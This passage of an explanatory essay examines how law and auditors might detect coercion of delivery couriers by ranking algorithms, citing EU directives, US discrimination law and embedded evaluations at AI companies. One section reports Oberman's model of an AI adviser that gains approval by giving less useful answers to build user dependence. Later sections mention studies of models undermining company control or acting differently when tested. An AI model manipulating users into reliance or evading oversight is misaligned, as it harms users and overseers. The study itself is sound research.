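- Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

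The first of these would be useful in version 3, because a firm cannot tell couriers how its optimiser ranks them without first finding out, so it would have to look for the penalty. But the ban on undue pressure protects only workers with an employment relationship, and many couriers are officially self-employed. The directive therefore presumes that a person is an employee if the platform controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

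Most couriers cannot use these rights yet. EU countries had to write them into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, cited by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, as Simet and Bacciarelli reported.

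A directive generally does not bind a private company until a country has put it into national law. So a courier in Berlin cannot sue her platform for breaking it, although the Court of Justice can fine Germany for being late. According to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken workers' existing protections.

### Two kinds of discrimination

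American discrimination law distinguishes intention from effect more clearly than any of these rules. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The Bologna court found that Deliveroo had committed indirect discrimination, a similar concept to disparate impact in European law.

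In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will disadvantage a group is not enough to violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for public jobs, knowing that this would exclude many women because nearly all veterans were men. The Court upheld the policy, reasoning that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on a group. The same distinction separates the terror bomber, who intends to kill civilians, from the tactical bomber, who only foresees their deaths.

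Federal employment law goes further. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer's good intentions did not excuse requiring a high school diploma and test scores that excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers and had no proven connection to the job. Under a later statute, once workers show that a practice has such an effect, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the workers can still win if the employer refuses an alternative that would work as well and exclude fewer of them.

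Discrimination is a different wrong from coercion. Suppose a delivery firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and its ranking rule demotes 20 of the men and 50 of the women, perhaps because more of the women look after children in the evening. 80% of the men and 50% of the women keep their rank. The women's rate is 62.5% of the men's, well below the four-fifths threshold that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. The firm might have to explain why it could not pay more for late shifts instead.

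A firm can remove the discrimination by spreading the pressure evenly. If the rule demoted 35 men and 35 women instead, the disparity would disappear, but 70 couriers would still lose their rank for staying at home, and each would be under the same pressure as before.

### The American retreat from effect tests

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to the order, these rules make employers almost automatically guilty when groups have different outcomes, even if they had no discriminatory policy or intention. That overstates employment law, since employers can defend a practice as necessary. The order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own cases. But they have less help, because the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has halted its disparate-impact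 investigations, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*.

States have also moved away from effect tests for AI. A 2025 Texas law makes companies liable for discriminatory AI only if they intended to discriminate. A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to take care to avoid discrimination by AI, whether or not they intended it, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement in May (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

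The replacement applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and instead confirms that Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply to automated decisions, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. It also drops the requirement to assess a system's impact, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

The remaining protection is mostly a right to information. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a company must disclose when it uses software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, public benefits and some other matters. If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the software's role in plain language, and she can ask how to correct inaccurate data about her. Scores and predictions are not open to correction. A courier covered by the law might learn that software had lowered her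 rank, but the law would not by itself give her a right to decline late shifts.

### Should an effect be enough?

Intention is easy to avoid and hard to prove, especially when the company holds the evidence. The manager in version 1 could stop writing rules, give an optimiser the goal of filling late shifts, and never ask how it does so. Couriers would face the same penalty, but his emails would contain nothing about it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that several American constitutional doctrines, including equal protection, assume that humans make the decisions. If only human intentions count in law, companies have a reason to let software decide.

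Even a human who makes the final decision may not know what influenced it. Wilson and Caliskan had more than 500 people choose job candidates, some with the help of a simulated AI that made recommendations based on race. Without AI, they chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, they did so 90.4% of the time. The AI's bias was extreme, so ordinary hiring software may influence people much less. But an investigator who looked only for racist intentions among the participants could easily have missed the AI's influence. The result also casts doubt on rules that rely on a human to approve an algorithm's decisions.

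Firms need to know in advance what the law forbids, but an effect test such as "undue pressure" gives them little guidance about whether a penalty of 10, 40 or 160 is too much. Nearly all management and advertising aims to change what people do, so a law against altering behaviour would cover far too much without further conditions, such as the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. Compliance costs can also be heavy for small companies, which Virginia's governor gave as one reason for vetoing a bill on AI discrimination in 2025.

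The most serious objection is that effect tests can punish people who did nothing wrong. This objection is strong against prison, fairly strong against large fines and weak against an order to stop. If a regulator tells a firm that one of its penalties is harmful, the firm has no good claim to keep it, however innocently the penalty began. European law partly follows this pattern, since a regulator can stop an aggressive sales practice without proving negligence but cannot issue a data protection fine unless it proves negligence. Even Section 76, which seems to be an exception because it allows prison for people who only ought to have known the effect of their behaviour, requires negligence and not just a serious effect. It also requires repeated behaviour and a close relationship.

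### The courier under each test

Suppose the courier is an employee in Italy, where the Platform Work Directive is now national law. Suppose also that she needs 400 a week and that her contracts promise she may decline any shift without a penalty. Section 76 and the consumer directive do not cover her, so the rows for those two laws apply their standards as if they did. The duress row uses the English test.

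| Test | 1. Manager fills shifts | 2. Firm keeps the rule | 3. Optimiser finds the rule | 4. Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duress | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, as nobody threatens her | Unlikely, as each threat is small |
| "Knows or ought to know" (section 76) | Yes, if the effect is serious | Yes, if the effect is serious | Only if the firm should have checked | Only for firms that should have known about the others |
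| Aggressive practice | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Manipulation (AI Act) | No, the rule is open | No, the rule is open | Possibly, while the penalty is hidden | No, the rules are open |
| Undue pressure (Platform Work Directive) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, as each penalty is small |
| Disparate treatment | No | No | No | No |
| Disparate impact | Only if it hits one group harder | Only if it hits one group harder | Only if it hits one group harder | Only if a firm's own rule does |

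Version 3 shows the value of an effect test, since the courier has a much better chance under the Platform Work Directive than under the law of duress. Version 4 is difficult even without a requirement of intention, because each test applies to one firm at a time. Competition law can cover several firms together, and EU law bans agreements with the "object or effect" of restricting competition. But the four firms made no agreement, and adopting similar rules independently is not enough.

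Her simplest claim is for breach of contract, which does not require coercion. A firm that breaks a contract generally has to pay for the loss even if the breach was accidental, so she could sue over the promise that she may decline shifts. Without that promise, she would need a law giving every courier the right to decline shifts. Each firm in version 4 would then break that law with its own 40, regardless of what it knew about the other three.

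## How can an auditor test for coercion without proving intent?

Most of the courier's legal claims depend on facts she can't see, such as which shifts the software would have offered her if she had never declined late work. An auditor with access to the firm's records could find out.

In a structural audit, the auditor would look at what happens to couriers who say no, rather than for signs that someone wanted to pressure them, as she would in an intent-based audit.

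| | Intent-based audit | Structural audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did anyone aim to pressure couriers? | What happens to couriers who refuse? |
| Evidence it needs | Objectives, design documents, messages, minutes, any reasoning that the software writes out | Rankings, pay, local job vacancies, appeal records, who can change the rule, interviews with couriers |
| What it can find early | A planned penalty that the firm has not yet used | A penalty that nobody at the firm has noticed |
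| What it misses | Penalties that nobody chose or wrote down | Motives, and threats that leave no trace in the data |

In version 1, an auditor looking for intent could settle the case in an afternoon by finding one email from the manager about filling late shifts. In version 3, the optimiser found the penalty by itself, so the firm's files contain no such email. But a structural audit can miss coercion too. If a manager phones one courier and threatens to cut her shifts, and she gives in, her ranking never changes and the data look normal.

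### Comparing a person's options

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a way to write down what a structural audit measures. It builds on the "capability approach" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. Money alone is a poor guide to this. A two-storey house, for example, provides safe shelter only to someone who can manage the stairs.

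Q is the set of all the ways of living open to a person, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society around her. Q* contains only those that keep her above a basic minimum of things such as health, safety and control over her surroundings. Her considered values, v, give each option a separate rating on each of her goals, so she doesn't have to say how much money an evening with her children is worth. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

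An interaction changes her options from Q to Q′. To be permissible, it must meet two conditions:

1. If Q* contained something before, Q*′ must contain something afterwards.
2. For every option b that nothing else in Q beat, Q′ must contain some b′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b) on every goal.

The interaction must leave the affected person some way to live above the minimum, and it must not take away her best options without replacing them. Neither condition depends on anyone's intention, and both apply whether a person or an AI system changes her options.

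Suppose the courier has two goals, income and free evenings, and the basic minimum is the 400 a week she needs.

| Option | Without the ranking rule | With the ranking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Work the two late shifts | 600, neither evening free | 600, neither evening free |
| Decline them | 540, both evenings free | 380, both evenings free |
| Take the other job | 350, both evenings free | 350, both evenings free |

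The rule meets the first condition because she can still earn 600 by working late, but it fails the second because she can no longer earn 540 and keep her evenings free.

Neither result is quite what an auditor of coercion needs. Many robberies would meet the first condition, since the victim can usually live above the minimum after handing over his wallet. The second condition is very strict, and a penalty of 1 would fail it. A more useful test applies the minimum only to the options in which the courier refuses. She has no acceptable alternative if

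max(pay if she stays and declines, pay elsewhere) < what she needs.

Without the rule, the left side is 540, well above 400. With it, the left side is 380.

London and Heidari's definition of coercion adds an agent who uses force, or threatens to make a person's options worse unless she chooses as he wants, and who has no independent right to do so. One of their examples is a firm that controls access to online job listings and demands private information from anyone who wants to see them. "Agent" in their model means a human being, so the optimiser in version 3 can break the second condition without coercing anyone. They also warn against using their criteria in software that checks compliance automatically, because they expect serious ethical and technical problems.

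### What a person can still guarantee

Comparing a person's options before and after a single interaction can miss a slow loss of power. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) considers an AI system that can only give advice. A driver asks it for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and could not find the way alone. Nobody would have penalised her for ignoring its advice, and the same was true of most of the Claude users discussed earlier.

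Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

- It must not depend on a guess about which goals people are likely to have.
- It must track the ability to change outcomes, not the good luck of facing pleasant ones.
- It must give the adviser no power if its messages have no effect, and the power of someone acting directly if the person always obeys.
- It must allow subtraction, so that a loss of power comes out as a single number.

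The person's power is then what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W = max over her plans, min over the adviser's messages, of the value she gets.

The person being advised chooses the plan that does best against the worst messages the adviser could send, and W is how well that plan does against them. Oberman calculates W for every set of goals she might have. The adviser's power is the furthest its messages could move events from what would have happened without it. W depends on what the adviser could do, whether or not it wishes her harm. Oberman compares this to Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of a master.

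An auditor can measure domination the same way. If the courier's firm has no ranking rule but could introduce any penalty, the most she can *guarantee* herself with her evenings free is 350, from the other job. An enforceable promise never to impose a penalty above 40 would raise that guarantee to 500 without changing her pay this week.

Oberman's main results concern how reliance grows. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message,

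new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how much the message builds it. Suppose the adviser earns a reward whenever the user approves of an answer, and users who rely on it more approve more readily. It can then gain by giving slightly less useful answers that make the user more dependent, provided the relationship lasts long enough.

In Oberman's example, reliance doesn't fade. An answer that builds dependence lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 now and, if the user has no reliance yet, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. The first such answer gains back 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is more. If the sessions never ended, the adviser's best strategy would be to build dependence for 64 rounds, by which time the user would follow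 the adviser about 47% of the time.

The most important theorem for auditors is that a single check at launch cannot limit the eventual loss. The check certifies how much influence the adviser has on the first day. Conversations then increase that influence, even though each message would pass on its own. An outside cap on influence, enforced throughout, does limit how much of her guarantee the person can lose. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build dependence. Neither measure restores what she has already lost.

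These proofs use a very simple model in which the person either obeys the advice or does what she would have done anyway, and never uses it to form a better plan of her own. Her goals and skills also stay the same, although people who stop navigating probably get worse at it. But one-off checks have the same problem outside advice. An optimiser that passes an audit in January may have learned to impose a penalty by March, so the firm needs either repeated audits or a cap that the optimiser cannot change.

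### Auditing the courier's firm

Suppose an auditor visits the firm in version 3 and looks for a penalty by comparing couriers who decline late shifts with couriers who accept them. The decliners average 360 a week and the others 600. The late shifts themselves account for 60 of the 240 difference. The remaining 180 may not all be a penalty, because some couriers who decline are also slow, and the software would have ranked them lower anyway.

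A better method is to rerun the ranking software on the firm's stored records, treating shifts that couriers declined as if the firm had never offered them. The optimiser must not learn during the reruns, or the auditor would be measuring a different rule each time.

| Records the software uses | Weekly value of the courier's shifts |
|---|---|
| The real records | 380 |
| Her refusals removed, everyone else's kept | 560 |
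| Everyone's refusals removed | 540 |

Rerunning the software without only the one courier's refusals exaggerates the penalty, because she then overtakes colleagues whom the software is still demoting. Removing everyone's refusals shows that she would earn 540 without the rule instead of 380, so the penalty is 160. If the firm will not allow reruns, the auditor could ask it to ignore refusals for a month in some randomly chosen districts. If it won't do that either, the auditor could get a rougher answer by comparing couriers who have similar speeds and routes but different numbers of refusals.

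She should also ask couriers what they think happens when they decline, since the pressure on them depends on what they believe.

Next, the auditor checks whether the courier's outside option is realistic. A job advertised at 350 is not much use if it requires a car the courier doesn't have, or if there are ten vacancies for a hundred couriers. If the courier could get the job, its pay greatly affects the result.

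| | Other job pays 350 | Other job pays 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Best income without late work, no ranking rule | 540 | 540 |
| Best income without late work, with the rule | 380, by staying | 500, by leaving |
| What the rule costs her if she refuses late work | 160 | 40 |
| Compared with the 400 she needs | 20 less | 100 more |
| What she can guarantee if the firm may set any penalty | 350 | 500 |

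When a job paying 500 is available, a courier who declines late work and stays still loses 160 under the ranking rule, and the rule may still break her contract. But she can refuse late work and still pay her rent, so she has an acceptable alternative. The auditor would expect couriers to resign rather than accept late work. Reporting only the penalty would be a mistake, because it is the same in both columns.

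The figures also have margins of error. If the auditor can only place the penalty between 130 and 190, the courier would have between 350 and 410 after declining, and the auditor can't tell whether she falls below 400. A more useful report would estimate how many of the firm's couriers would probably fall below what they need, since their rents and families differ.

Then the auditor tests appeals. She picks 50 demotions she knows to be wrong, for instance because the app recorded a refusal while the courier's phone had no signal, and tracks those couriers' complaints. If the firm corrects 45 of them within two days, couriers have a real way to contest the ranking. If it corrects five after three weeks, even the successful couriers have each lost 480 by then. In version 3, the staff who review appeals would struggle because they don't know the penalty exists.

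Finally, she asks the firm to switch the penalty off for a week. A manager who can do so with one instruction controls the penalty. If nobody knows how, or only the software's developer can do it, the firm has given the optimiser more power than the firm can supervise.

### Why version 4 passes

An auditor who did all of this at one of the four firms in version 4 would find a penalty of 40, which alone leaves the courier enough to live on. Audits of the other three firms would find the same, but the four penalties together leave her too little to live on.

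In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests of AI models. A public agency could deal with one AI-written comment on a proposed rule, but a million of them might overwhelm it even if each is polite, accurate and within the model's policies. They argue that we need to test the whole system in which people use the models, as well as the individual models.

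For the courier, this means auditing her week across all four firms instead of auditing one firm. She could ask each firm for her data, as Uber's drivers did, and give all four sets to the auditor. A regulator could also make each firm measure and report its penalty. The reported penalties add up to 160, but that total is accurate only if they don't affect one another. If a courier demoted by one firm can pick up extra daytime shifts from another, the true total is lower. If the firms share their rankings, it may be higher.

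### What New York's audits cover

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent audit within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. The law sets no pass mark, and the audits don't examine what applicants can refuse or where else they could work.

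The audits don't measure even discrimination very well. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

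Many audits also lacked information about applicants' race or sex, which can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 30 of another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. Without that last group, women advance at 0.9 times the rate of men. If everyone in that group was a woman, the tool advanced 75 of 200 women, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools could often be breaking the four-fifths rule of thumb once missing data was taken into account. They also criticise auditing a tool in isolation, since hiring may combine several tools and human decisions.

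Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city received only two complaints in two years, but that is weak evidence that applicants were content. Many did not know that software had screened them, according to the comptroller's press release, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

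An auditor can't test a public agency's AI tool, such as a benefits system, for coercion without knowing that it exists. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use and still has no complete list.

The study of Uber by Binns and colleagues comes closer to the courier's audit because it followed drivers' pay over time. But an auditor can't use drivers' own records to find out whether the software punishes refusals. That would require rerunning the software or changing how it treats some drivers.

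### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests such models. The six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

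An auditor with good access may still be unable to show the public the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers know how much is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

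In November, OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

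OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

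These evaluators have most of the evidence that an intent-based audit needs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. An evaluator could search such reasoning for a plan to pressure someone, but would also need to know whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

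Evaluators embedded in AI companies lack some of the evidence a structural audit needs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. This refers to procedures inside AI companies, such as how a company responds when a model does something worrying. But if a delivery firm used one of these models to rank couriers, the delivery firm would hold the records of refusals, pay and appeals, so even complete access to the AI company would not show what happened to a courier who stayed at home.

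An auditor may also depend on the company she audits. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. An evaluator that could not afford to lose its main client would have its own reason not to say no to that client.

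### Would every employer fail the test?

Refusing to work is costly in almost any job. If the courier stopped working, she would lose all her pay and the firm would eventually drop her. Her best other job pays 350, so she has no acceptable alternative. A structural test that flagged this would flag many ordinary employers, so it would be of little use to a regulator.

Part of the answer is to count only the penalty of 160, not the 60 in pay for shifts she didn't work. A café that doesn't pay a waiter for a shift he declined hasn't penalized him.

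This does not deal with the courier who never turns up, because losing all her future shifts is also a penalty. The auditor therefore needs a moral baseline too, as Wertheimer's test does. The courier's contracts let her decline any shift, but a contract that required her to work on Fridays would set a different baseline.

Two auditors could therefore agree that the penalty is 160 but disagree about whether it is coercive. They should say which baseline they used, and a regulator might ask for the result under more than one. The choice of baseline makes a structural audit less neutral than its figures make it look, but testing for intent does not avoid the problem. Almost every employer intends to influence what its staff do, so the auditor would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

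### Gaming the measures

Firms can try to avoid an audit. New York's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies largely decide whether their own tools do. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that some avoided publishing audits by arguing that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. A rule that covered every system affecting shifts or pay, whether or not a person approved the result, would make audits harder to avoid.

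A firm that can't avoid the audit may do just enough to pass it. If it knows that the auditor's threshold is 400, it could cut the penalty from 160 to 139, which leaves the courier with 401. This is partly compliance, since she can now pay her rent, but a colleague who needs 420 would still fall short. That is another reason to publish how many couriers fall short instead of a single pass or fail.

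An audit of rankings can miss a penalty if the firm changes the penalty's form. For example, the firm might stop lowering anyone's rank and instead send couriers who decline late work to the restaurants with the longest queues. Those couriers would earn less for the same hours, even though their rank had not fallen. The auditor should therefore measure income and hours as well as rank. She should also choose her own sample of records, because Gerchick and colleagues warn that auditors can pick data that make a tool look fairer than it is.

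A firm can easily fake an appeals process. If it automatically rejected every complaint within an hour, its average response time would look excellent. The auditor therefore follows demotions that she already knows to be wrong and counts how many the firm reverses.

Even a good measure will not help if the firm can ignore the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside AI companies may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A delivery firm could likewise learn about the 160 and keep the rule. But the first audit report would then give an intent-based auditor who returned the following year evidence that the firm knew.
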